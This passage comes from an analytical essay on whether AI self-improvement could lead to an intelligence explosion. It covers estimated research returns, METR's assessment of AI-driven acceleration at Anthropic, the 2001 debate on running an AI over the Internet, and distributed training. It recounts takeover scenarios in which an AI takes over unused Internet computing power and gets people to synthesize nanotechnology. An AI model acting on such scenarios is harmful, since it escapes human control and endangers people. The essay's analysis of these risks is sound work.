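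This is a serious objection, though it partly depends on the scale used, since the usual chess rating is logarithmic. It also applies more to the intelligence of a single machine than to the number of machines. If somebody halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run two, which doubles the amount of labour without making either one smarter.

### Measuring the returns to AI software research

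Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from this possibility. It assumes that AI can do all AI research and that the number of chips stays fixed, so only the software improves.

The basic example has one AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI needs, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. In one version, the next halving takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The halvings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In the other version, the next halving takes three papers, and each halving takes a quarter less time than the one before, starting with 2 months and then 1.5. Infinitely many halvings would then take eight months in total.

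Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Progress speeds up if each halving takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times the software's capacity doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, and growth is exponential if r is exactly 1. Estimating r doesn't require an AI that can do research, because r compares effort with results no matter who makes the effort.

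The estimates use human research. To measure the results, researchers look at how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same performance as before. To measure the effort, they count the people working in the field. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If the total amount of research had also doubled every nine months, r would be 1. The research organisation Epoch estimated 1.4, which corresponds to research doubling about every twelve and a half months. Forethought also reports Epoch's estimates for other kinds of software:

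| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of the true-or-false kind | 3.5 |

A preliminary analysis by Epoch suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition. Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1, and that AI able to do all AI research could therefore start an intelligence explosion on existing chips.

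This is much better evidence than either side had in 1998, but it does not settle the question. Epoch's range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so both outcomes remain possible. A count of researchers does not measure how good they are. The researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year, so crediting them with all the progress makes the estimate of r too high. On the other hand, the efficiency figures leave out new abilities, which Forethought considers more important than doing old tasks more efficiently.

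The difference between an explosion and a fizzle can also be smaller at first than the words suggest. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so even in this fizzle the software becomes about 30 times as capable in less than a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Steady exponential growth would require r to be exactly 1, which seems very unlikely. Yudkowsky's argument about the soft takeoff "keyhole" relies on the same idea. But Forethought suggests that growth could stay close to exponential on average, even if the underlying process isn't exponential. People might slow AI research when progress frightens them and speed it up when they become impatient, much as governments tightened and relaxed Covid rules as cases rose and fell.

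### The time each round takes

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts Hanson's question into one equation. If A is the efficiency of AI software and the number of chips is fixed, then

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

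The 1% task is the special case where λ is 1. If difficulty stays constant, β is 0 and A goes to infinity in a finite time. If difficulty rises by 1% per step, β is 1 and A grows exponentially. If it rises by 2% per step, β is 2 and A grows by the same amount each year.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential eventually becomes infinite. But the equation leaves out the generation time, the delay before each new system can start work. If the difficulty of the 1% task stayed constant, then after about 1,340 steps the engineer would have to finish each complete redesign in less than a second.

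Suppose instead that no step can take less than a day, perhaps because the engineer has to test its new design. The engineer reaches that limit after about 87 weeks, when it is seven times as intelligent as at the start. From then on its intelligence grows by 1% a day, doubling every 70 days and increasing about 38-fold in a year, but it never becomes infinite.

The paper proves more generally that growth can become infinite by some date only if the gains add up to infinity while the rounds take a finite total time. If the rounds take 1 week, 1/2 a week, 1/3 of a week and so on, their total time has no limit, so only a finite number of them can happen before any given date. Growth then never becomes infinite, even if each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A.

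If the rounds shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, infinitely many of them fit into just over 100 weeks. Growth can then become infinite in that time even if the gains shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on. The time per round therefore matters much more than the size of each gain.

This makes literal infinity very unlikely, because somebody or something has to train and test each new system. It also means that rising growth rates are not a sign of approaching infinity. An AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is growing faster than exponentially, but if that pattern continues, its growth curve will never become vertical. The explosion Good described did not need to be infinite, so none of this is very reassuring.

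### Anthropic's rate of improvement

Until 2026, all the evidence on returns came from research that people did. That year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed look so far at a company where AI does much of the work. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

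METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment, whose main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

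The result depends on which models are counted. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed.

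METR tentatively guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On these figures, AI help alone would have raised the old rate of progress by about 70%. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

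Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which one would need to estimate r. METR also noted that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

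### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

In August 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk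 of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share offering that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with a great deal of private data, and it adds little to METR's measurements as evidence that a loop already exists.

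Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the observed data already met the threshold. She also calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half and only the algorithms speed up, they have to advance three times as fast to double the total. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

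Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In one simple model, these matter equally, so if the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, four times the labour only doubles the output. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra then added Hanson's effect. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. She guessed that after several months the help would have to be worth about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve times. The two figures are close, but Cotra's depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. The staff's reports are also uncertain, because people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

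### Whether the loop sustains itself

The acceleration at Anthropic goes against the pattern Hanson saw in chip design, where better tools made engineers more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law. Better AI has apparently made AI researchers effective enough to speed up their progress, even though the easy ideas are running out. Yudkowsky had said AI would differ in this way, and the acceleration is the best evidence so far that the improver can get smarter faster than improvements get harder, at least for a while.

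But a self-sustaining loop has to do more than speed up once. Suppose a company gives all its researchers a tool that makes them ten times as productive, and the tool never improves again. Progress jumps, then slows as ideas get harder to find. Comparing the year after the jump with the year before would still show a large acceleration, and METR's published figure is a comparison of this kind. If Cotra is right that the help researchers get has to keep growing to maintain the new speed, a doubled rate that lasts for a year suggests that the help has been growing, but does not show how long that growth can continue.

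People are also still essential to the process. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". The 1% engineer of 2026 is a company with human employees, a growing supply of chips and a lot of help from AI. Its progress is clearest on tasks with definite answers, and METR was unsure how far the benchmark gains carry over to other work.

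A clearer sign would be a rate of progress that kept rising while staff and computing power grew no faster than before, though this might be hard to recognise at first. With Epoch's central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. With 0.8, the bottom of Epoch's range, each would take 19% longer than the last. If the first doubling took 30 days, the second would take 25 days at 1.4 and 36 days at 0.8, a gap too small to see in benchmark data as uncertain as METR's. The seventh would take 9 days at 1.4 and 85 days at 0.8.

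## Whether an early AI could use computers scattered over the Internet

An AI that had run out of ways to improve its code could still gain from more computing power, and around 2000 much of that power was in ordinary PCs connected to the Internet. Running one program across many such machines, joined by a slow network, is called dispersed computing. In May and June 2001, members of the Extropians list argued about whether an AI could think while running this way. If it could, a shortage of hardware would hardly delay a takeoff; otherwise, an early AI would be limited to the machines its makers could put in one room.

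### Plans before 2001

Nick Bostrom had already considered the possibility in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He reported that the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, while one project hoped to get 10 trillion from the home computers of a hundred thousand volunteers. He thought this approach worked best for tasks that are very easy to divide, such as trying every possible key to a code. But he also expected brain simulations to be fairly easy to divide, so huge ones might someday run over the Internet. He left this possibility out of his forecast, which he based on the supercomputer.

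Bostrom estimated the brain's power at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each volunteer's computer would have supplied about 100 million, so matching a brain would take a million of them on his low estimate and a billion on his high one.

The connections between the computers would have been a worse problem, because the parts of a brain simulation have to exchange a lot of data even if the simulation is easy to divide. Bostrom's high estimate assumes 100 billion neurons, each sending about 100 signals a second of 5 bits each. If a million computers share the work, each simulates 100,000 neurons, which produce 50 million bits of signals a second. A telephone modem of the time carried at most 56,000 bits a second, so it would have been nearly 900 times too slow even if the computer sent each signal to only one other machine.

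By the time Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000, he had given up on running his finished program over the Internet. He now thought that the hardware in the institute's basement might be enough, or that the project might rent a supercomputer for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If neither was enough, the researchers would keep working and try again when a much better supercomputer became available.

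In the plan, Yudkowsky also expressed some doubts about parallel computing, where many processors work on one program at the same time. He hoped that programs in Flare, a language he wanted to create, would run at least ten times as fast on a hundred processors. But he expected the parallel version of a program to be about ten times slower than the ordinary version on a single processor. On these figures, a hundred processors would only just make up for the slowdown from writing the program in parallel form.

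He also imagined a "Planetary AI Pool", through which AIs on many computers would share useful rules. He thought the pool would apply far more computing power to small improvements in code, but no more intelligence than the best single machine could achieve. The objection he faced sixteen months later was close to this last point.

### Jones's question and Rogers's objection

The 2001 argument began when Yudkowsky mentioned that many people considered a slow singularity silly. On 25 May, Spike Jones asked whether the computers of 2001 could support anything faster if somebody built a seed AI that year. Yudkowsky answered that the Internet already had enough computing power for a greater-than-human mind. He thought the hardware would probably either be enough for a hard takeoff or so inadequate that the AI would not significantly affect society.

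Events have not fitted this choice well. Current AI systems have a large effect on programming and research, but they have not produced a hard takeoff. Hardware can be powerful enough for an AI to have a large effect without being powerful enough for it to improve itself within days.

On 27 May, Rogers (2001), in *AI over the Internet*, replied that Yudkowsky's conclusion did not follow. He wrote that spreading the work over the Internet would reduce performance for most problems, including essentially every plausible AI design. He thought few programmers knew this because few had worked with such systems. If slow connections did not matter, he argued, processors would have developed differently over the previous ten or twenty years. He considered it far more realistic for an AI to run on a local cluster, with its makers adding nearby machines as needed.

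Rogers gave protein folding as an example of a problem that might be intractable even with every computer on the Internet. Yudkowsky's fast scenario depended on solving it, because he expected an AI to use proteins to build nanotechnology. In a postscript from 2000, Bostrom noted that IBM was designing a supercomputer for the problem, called Blue Gene, that would perform more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the final shapes of most proteins accurately, but not how they fold. It trained for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. Rogers had therefore underestimated how much a better method could do, but AlphaFold ran on a local cluster of the kind he recommended.

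Yudkowsky replied that people find it hard to program scattered computers because they did not evolve to do it. If humans had evolved to write code instead of to see, they would think it impossible to turn trillions of incoming photons into a picture of moving objects. He agreed that nobody should start an AI on the Internet. But if human programmers could write programs for scattered machines at all, he argued, a mature seed AI that had developed on a cluster should adapt easily to using those machines.

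Rogers thought this missed the point, because an AI that was able to move to the Internet might still be less capable once it got there. He wrote that the performance of systems spread over many machines reaches a peak as machines are added and then declines, and that an AI running on the Internet would reach its peak very early. He expected a seed AI to know enough mathematics to work this out and stay where it was. He asked Yudkowsky to explain how an AI would get around these limits "without invoking magic".

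### Why more machines can make a program slower

In his last message, Rogers named the basic principle, Amdahl's law, without giving the formula. The computer designer Gene Amdahl had argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be divided limits the benefit of extra processors. If N machines can share a proportion p of the work, and one machine has to do the rest, the program runs faster by a factor of

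1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 95% of a program's work can be split among machines, ten machines run it 6.9 times as fast as one, and a thousand run it 19.6 times as fast. The speed-up never passes 20 times, because the remaining 5% takes as long as it does on one machine.

Amdahl's law does not explain Rogers's peak, though, since in this formula another machine always helps a little. Performance declines only if each machine also adds some cost, such as time spent waiting for messages. As an illustration, suppose that each machine adds a fraction c of the program's original running time. The speed-up is then

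1 / ((1 − p) + p/N + cN).

The table uses p = 0.99 and c = 0.000001:

| Machines | Speed-up by Amdahl's law alone | Speed-up with the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.99 |

With the added cost, performance peaks at about a thousand machines, and a million machines are slightly slower than one.

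If one machine would need a day to do the job, a millionth of the running time is 0.086 seconds, roughly the time a message needs to cross the Internet. The table therefore describes a job in which each machine has to exchange just one message with a central computer, which deals with the machines one at a time.

If each machine needs a thousand such exchanges, c is 0.001 and the best possible speed-up is about 14, with 31 machines. If each needs a million, several machines are slower than one. On a local network with delays a thousand times shorter, the million-exchange job would run about 14 times as fast on 31 machines as on one. This is why Rogers expected a cluster to outperform computers connected over the Internet at work that needs constant communication.

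But he was wrong to describe the peak as a general rule. The overhead grows in proportion to the number of machines only if a central computer has to deal with each one separately. Machines can often combine their results in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, and a million machines then need only 20 rounds. If each round adds the same overhead of a millionth, the speed-up stays close to 100. SETI@home needed even less coordination, since its volunteers' computers never had to communicate with each other.

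Amdahl's formula also assumes the job stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. Suppose a thousand machines spend 5% of their time on work that can't be divided among them, and the other 95% on work they share equally. A single machine would need about 950 times as long to do all of it. The limit of 20 applies if an AI uses the extra machines to finish a fixed piece of thinking sooner, but not necessarily if it uses them to think about many more things.

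### Waiting a hundred million ticks

Yudkowsky argued that an AI could respond to the peak by changing how it thinks. It could send out many independent pieces of work and collect the results a second, a minute or an hour later. He accepted that this would not allow a larger "high-speed thought", but the AI could instead have a huge number of small, fast thoughts, or large, very slow ones. A human brain spread over the Internet would just slow down, because it cannot reorganise itself.

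He stated the problem in terms of S, the ratio of latency (the delay before a message from one part of a system reaches another) to one tick of the clock that paces the system's processors. Light crosses a room in a few billionths of a second, but a message over the Internet may take 0.1 seconds. A 1-gigahertz processor, typical of a good PC in 2001, ticks a billion times a second. It would tick 100 million times while it waited for the message, so S is 100 million.

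Yudkowsky credited the measure, with a question mark, to Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and another Extropian. In Sandberg (1999), *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the definition is

S = length / (speed × time),

where the length is the size of the system, the speed is that of its signals, and the time is one clock cycle or similar basic step. For the brain, Sandberg used a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres a second and a step of a thousandth of a second, which gives an S of 1. He put a microprocessor of 1999 at between 0.001 and 0.01.

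Sandberg's figure for the Internet was only about 3, which looks very different from Yudkowsky's. He assumed a length of a million metres and signals close to the speed of light, which gives about 3 if the basic step is a millisecond, as in the brain, but more than 3 million if it is a tick of a 1-gigahertz processor. So the Internet is extremely slow for a processor that needs data at every tick, but not for a mind whose basic steps take as long as a neuron's.

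Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before delays started to slow it down, because the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds. No two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. But the calculation covers only delays, and the modem example shows that the amount of data can also be an obstacle.

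A processor's clock speed is not a very good measure of how fast an AI thinks either. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. The chip needs at least about 4.5 millionths of a second for any matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network. In a delay of 0.1 seconds, its clock ticks 141 million times, but it could do at most about 22,000 of these multiplications in a row, which is still a long wait in the middle of a calculation.

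John Marlow, another list member, complained that everyone was assuming the Internet and computers of 2001, and asked what would happen when both improved. He also asked why nobody could link several basement clusters together. Connections now carry thousands of times as much data per second as a modem. But light still needs 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so the delay has fallen much less, and faster processors go through more clock ticks while they wait. Sandberg quotes the network engineer David Clark's remark that money can cure bandwidth problems, but "you can't bribe God" to change the speed of light.

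Yudkowsky argued that a high S shows only how long the parts of a mind have to work alone, not how much worse the mind would think. He was right, so Rogers could not prove his case from the speed of the network. But Yudkowsky had not shown that an AI would think only a little worse. Both needed to know how often the parts of a working AI have to exchange information, and in 2001 nobody had a working AI to measure.

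### The circularity problem

On the evening of 27 May, Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first Bitcoin payment, wrote that the only correct answer to whether an early AI could use computers scattered over the Internet was that nobody knew. He argued that the AI programs of the time might be hard to divide among computers, but they were also nowhere near human level. The archived message has lost its author's name, but Yudkowsky's reply attributes it to Finney.

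Finney then noticed a circularity in Yudkowsky's argument. An AI might need the Internet's computing power to become superhuman, but it might also have to be superhuman already to redesign itself for such an awkward machine, in which case it could do neither.

Finney also suggested a way around this problem, which he credited to Yudkowsky. The AI needed to be superhuman only at designing software. An "idiot savant" that was brilliant at programming and poor at everything else might redesign itself, gain the extra computing power and then improve its other abilities.

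Programming has since become one of the strongest skills of AI systems, so this kind of unevenness is realistic. But if intelligence needs constant communication between all its parts, even the best possible programmer could not make it run well over slow connections. Finney's suggestion therefore answers the objection that an early AI would be too stupid to use the Internet, but not Rogers's objection that using it would make the AI slower.

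In his reply, Yudkowsky made the Internet much less important to his case. If an AI got caught in this circle, people would have to wait until they could buy a large enough supercomputer. He thought this unlikely because he expected software to be the main constraint. If progress was steady, an AI that could take off using the Internet would be able to do so on the fastest supercomputer a month or two later, and on whatever machine its developers had used a month or two after that.

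He estimated that dispersed computing would bring a takeoff forward only slightly, but he still thought those months mattered, since a few of them "could easily be ten million lives" at the current death rate. *The Plan to Singularity* put that rate at 150,000 people a day, or ten million in 67 days.

The estimate assumes that a month or two of better programming can make up for a very large difference in hardware. Much of the progress in AI since then has come from larger computers, which suggests the gap could be years. In that case, it would matter much more whether Rogers was right.

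### Which kinds of thinking can be divided

Rogers made a stronger claim early on 28 May, writing that a loosely connected system can have only two of scalability, integrity and stability. He said that theorems supported this but did not cite any.

Integrity here means that the data stay correct and consistent. Suppose two computers on different continents hold copies of an AI's beliefs, and both revise the same belief at once. They can wait for each other before each change, which is slow, or carry on and risk ending up with conflicting copies. Rogers assumed that an AI needed both integrity and stability, so it would have to give up most of the benefit of extra machines. A job that took a basement cluster a day might take years over the Internet, and a seed AI might never become intelligent enough to improve itself further.

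Goertzel had more practical experience of this question than anyone else in the thread, because Webmind had worked through many cases. He was certain that some parts of a digital mind would suit the Internet very well, but that others would need a supercomputer or a powerful cluster. The latter included real-time conversation, perception and action, along with some logical thinking, where each step depends on the one before.

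For the other parts of a mind, he thought computers with a fast and permanent connection could help an AI learn new procedures. Each one would breed a population of candidate procedures and judge them with help from a central server that held the necessary knowledge. Computers that were only occasionally online, through a modem, could still search the AI's log files for better settings. Webmind had designed a system called Webworld to do such work, but it never got beyond a crude prototype.

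Yudkowsky agreed with Goertzel's division. He thought Rogers was imagining an AI as one large algorithm, when it would be a system of many components. If a component ran badly on the Internet, a seed AI could rewrite it with a different algorithm. The exceptions would be thoughts that involve many operations on a wide range of data, where nobody can predict which operations will need to communicate immediately. Those would stay on one fast machine while the rest of the mind ran across the Internet.

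Rogers replied on 2 June that a system of algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the distinction did not help. He thought every AI would need what he called strong "data inter-dependency", meaning each part of its knowledge would be closely connected with the rest. Only work with almost no effect on the AI's central thinking would run well on distant computers. Copying the data to those computers first would not solve the problem, because the computers would then have to keep all the copies consistent.

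*Human-level CPU power crossover date*, a message to the SL4 list, made the same point about shared data. A few fast channels can carry as much data as the brain's billions of slow ones, but a program that constantly needs access to a large shared memory loses as much time waiting as it gains from additional processors.

The shape of the network was another difficulty. Leitl (2001), in *AIs on the Internut*, observed that the Internet branched like a tree from a few main lines. He thought a mind would need something more like a mesh, with many connections between neighbours and a few long ones. He allowed that the situation might be different in several decades.

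The brain suggests that a large mind could work with slow connections even if its data are closely connected. Sandberg pointed out that people react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because fast local systems handle most tasks and slower ones contribute when necessary. A larger mind could have more such levels. His later article, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, describes the same arrangement, with groups of processors that stay synchronized internally and communicate with other groups on a slower timescale.

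Rogers's most accurate prediction was that the core of an AI would be a small program, probably under 50,000 lines, that would create vast and very complex structures. Seven years later, luzr made a similar prediction. Programmers can now write a basic language model in about a thousand lines. Such models fit Rogers's description much better than Yudkowsky's, in which an AI has many components, each with an algorithm that the AI could replace.

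### Training a model over the Internet

Training language models at first seemed to prove Rogers right. In ordinary training on many machines, each machine trains its own copy of the model on different text. After every step, the machines average their changes to keep the copies identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters stored in four bytes each, they must exchange 40 gigabytes per step. Sending that much once over a home connection of 100 million bits a second takes nearly an hour, and training requires many thousands of steps.

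In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had each group of machines train its own copy of a model for 500 steps before averaging the results. The copies drift apart during those steps, so it was not obvious that averaging them would work. In experiments with eight groups, the final model was as good as one from ordinary training, with one five-hundredth of the communication. This is very similar to Yudkowsky's proposal, in which parts work separately and combine their results later, though people rather than an AI designed this method.

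The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion word fragments. Up to 14 groups of machines on three continents took part at a time. They exchanged results every hundred steps and compressed each number from four bytes to one, which reduced the traffic by a factor of 400. The machines spent 83% of their time computing when spread around the world, and 96% when all were in the United States. Latency and slow connections took up the rest, so they slowed the work by far less than the orders of magnitude that Rogers had expected.

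But each of the 14 groups was a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors joined by very fast connections, so the project was much closer to Marlow's linked basement clusters than to a million home PCs. It was also small. In the same year, Meta used up to 16,000 H100s in one place to train a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion word fragments, which took about 630 times as much calculation.

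In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google tested how the DiLoCo method behaves as models grow. With well-chosen settings, it improved faster with model size than ordinary training did. If it had instead got steadily worse compared with ordinary training, Rogers's early peak would have returned at a larger scale. The largest models they trained had 10 billion parameters, so the result does not show that the trend continues to models a hundred times as large.

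Training by trial and error suits slow connections even better. In 2025, Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Computers around the world attempted mathematics and programming problems and sent their attempts to a central group of machines, which used them to improve the model and then sent out the new version. The method worked even though the distant computers often used a version that was a few steps old. INTELLECT-2 was a little better at mathematics and programming than the model it started from.

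Goertzel described nearly this arrangement, with distant machines generating candidates and a central system learning from them. Generating the candidates takes most of the computing power, so Rogers was wrong to think that distant machines could do only work that mattered little to the AI's central thinking. He was right that some work has to stay on closely connected machines.

### Ten thousand agents

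On 27 May 2001, Robert Wasley, who did not expect there to be a single AI, proposed dividing a problem among several intelligent systems, each with its own role, instead of spreading one mind over the Internet. The systems would exchange requests and conclusions, which requires far less communication than sharing every step of a thought.

AI companies now do this on a large scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which settled a question open for about 90 years. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

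That comes to 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent, if the agents divided the problem perfectly and wasted nothing, which they almost certainly did not. If they could share only 95% of the work, Amdahl's law implies that one agent would have needed at most 73 days. Only a comparison with a smaller team could show which figure is closer. But the result shows that thousands of separate minds can contribute to one very difficult piece of reasoning, as Yudkowsky and Wasley expected.

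Mathematics suits work divided among agents because they can explore different approaches separately, and a failure in one does not damage the others. A proof-checking program can also test a finished part exactly, so an agent can rely on another agent's result without repeating the work. A team designing a large program or planning a company's strategy would have to keep many more decisions consistent, which is the problem of integrity that Rogers raised.

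The proof is also not an example of dispersed computing, because it came from an internal OpenAI system that presumably ran on the company's own hardware in data centres with fast networks. The messages between agents would hardly have needed fast networks, though. An agent that writes 50 words a second produces about 300 bytes of text a second, so even a modem from 2001 could carry the output of more than 20 agents.

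The difficulty is running each agent. The largest models do not fit into the memory of a home computer, so several computers would have to hold different parts of the model and work in turn to produce each word. If ten computers each add a delay of 0.1 seconds, the model produces one word a second.

Alexander Borzunov and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Petals* (2022). It ran a language model with 176 billion parameters on scattered consumer graphics processors and produced about one word fragment per second. The same computers can work on many texts at once, which raises their total output but doesn't speed up any one text. Yudkowsky had accepted this limit from the start. Rogers expected such an AI to grow very slowly, and thought that one on better-designed hardware would overtake it, "probably unnoticed".

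## Whether experiments and computing time would hold the process back

Even an AI with plenty of computing power would have to wait for events in the outside world. Max More wrote in Hanson's 1998 symposium that a human-level mind running at very high speed would still need to conduct experiments and wait for the results.

### Kelly against "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly developed the objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. He quoted a scenario from the Singularity Institute's website in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the Internet's unused computing power within hours. It solves protein folding in a few more hours and e-mails rush orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

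He thought the scenario confused intelligence with work, and he called the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that reading all the existing literature would not reveal how cells age, because scientists have not yet made the necessary measurements. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but somebody has to check them against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

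Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask, so his argument is against instant results, not rapid progress. It also depends on the data being missing, which is not always the case. AlphaFold, for example, had to learn from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over fifty years, but it then predicted most other structures without new experiments.

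### How much a mind could learn from little data

Four months before Kelly's essay, Yudkowsky had argued in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that people greatly underestimate how much a good reasoner can learn from a few observations. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, one per second, in what looks like a code. After a month and a half, people have received about four million binary digits, which seem to form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later. By then physicists have a good theory of the geometry of the world in the pictures, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

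The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the people conclude that they are living in a simulation on the senders' computers. They eventually break into the senders' network and trick someone into mixing chemicals that become nanomachines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the theory it considered most likely. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal called this wrong, or at least misleading. For an apple, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which is too little for any webcam to record. A brilliant enough mind might think of general relativity after seeing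 the frames, but it could not use them to confirm the theory.

The story also states that one binary digit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even a perfect reasoner therefore needs about 30 yes-or-no results to choose among a billion equally likely theories. A reasoner that rules out only a quarter of the remaining theories with each result needs 73. A reader made a similar comparison in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky was writing at the time.

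Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can learn about a quantity from data that are uncorrelated with it. Kelly's collider is an example. If no existing measurement depends on the mass of an undiscovered particle, nobody can work out the mass by thinking harder about those measurements.

But a laboratory that needs 30 results can run all the tests at once if none depends on the result of another, and then it waits only for the slowest. An AI could save a lot of time by planning experiments this way.

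The story makes fast inference look easier than it would be. Its people do half a billion years of thinking in three days, about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, whereas Kuipers assumed a factor of a million. Another reader objected that the people could decode the pictures only because they already had a world of their own for comparison. The people also read the senders' physics papers and learned more from the experiments than the senders had. An AI could learn from human science in the same way, but only where people have already done the experiments.

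### Whether experiments are already as fast as they can be

In 2011, Sandberg asked the Extropians mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself. His seven candidates included gathering empirical information, software complexity and hardware supply. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) replied that none of the seven was likely to stop intelligence from rising to 100 or 1,000 times the human level.

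They agreed that some processes cannot be hurried, since nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But they thought nobody could tell in advance which experiments could not be hurried. For example, an AI might devise a tiny experiment that gives the same information sooner than growing a silicon crystal would.

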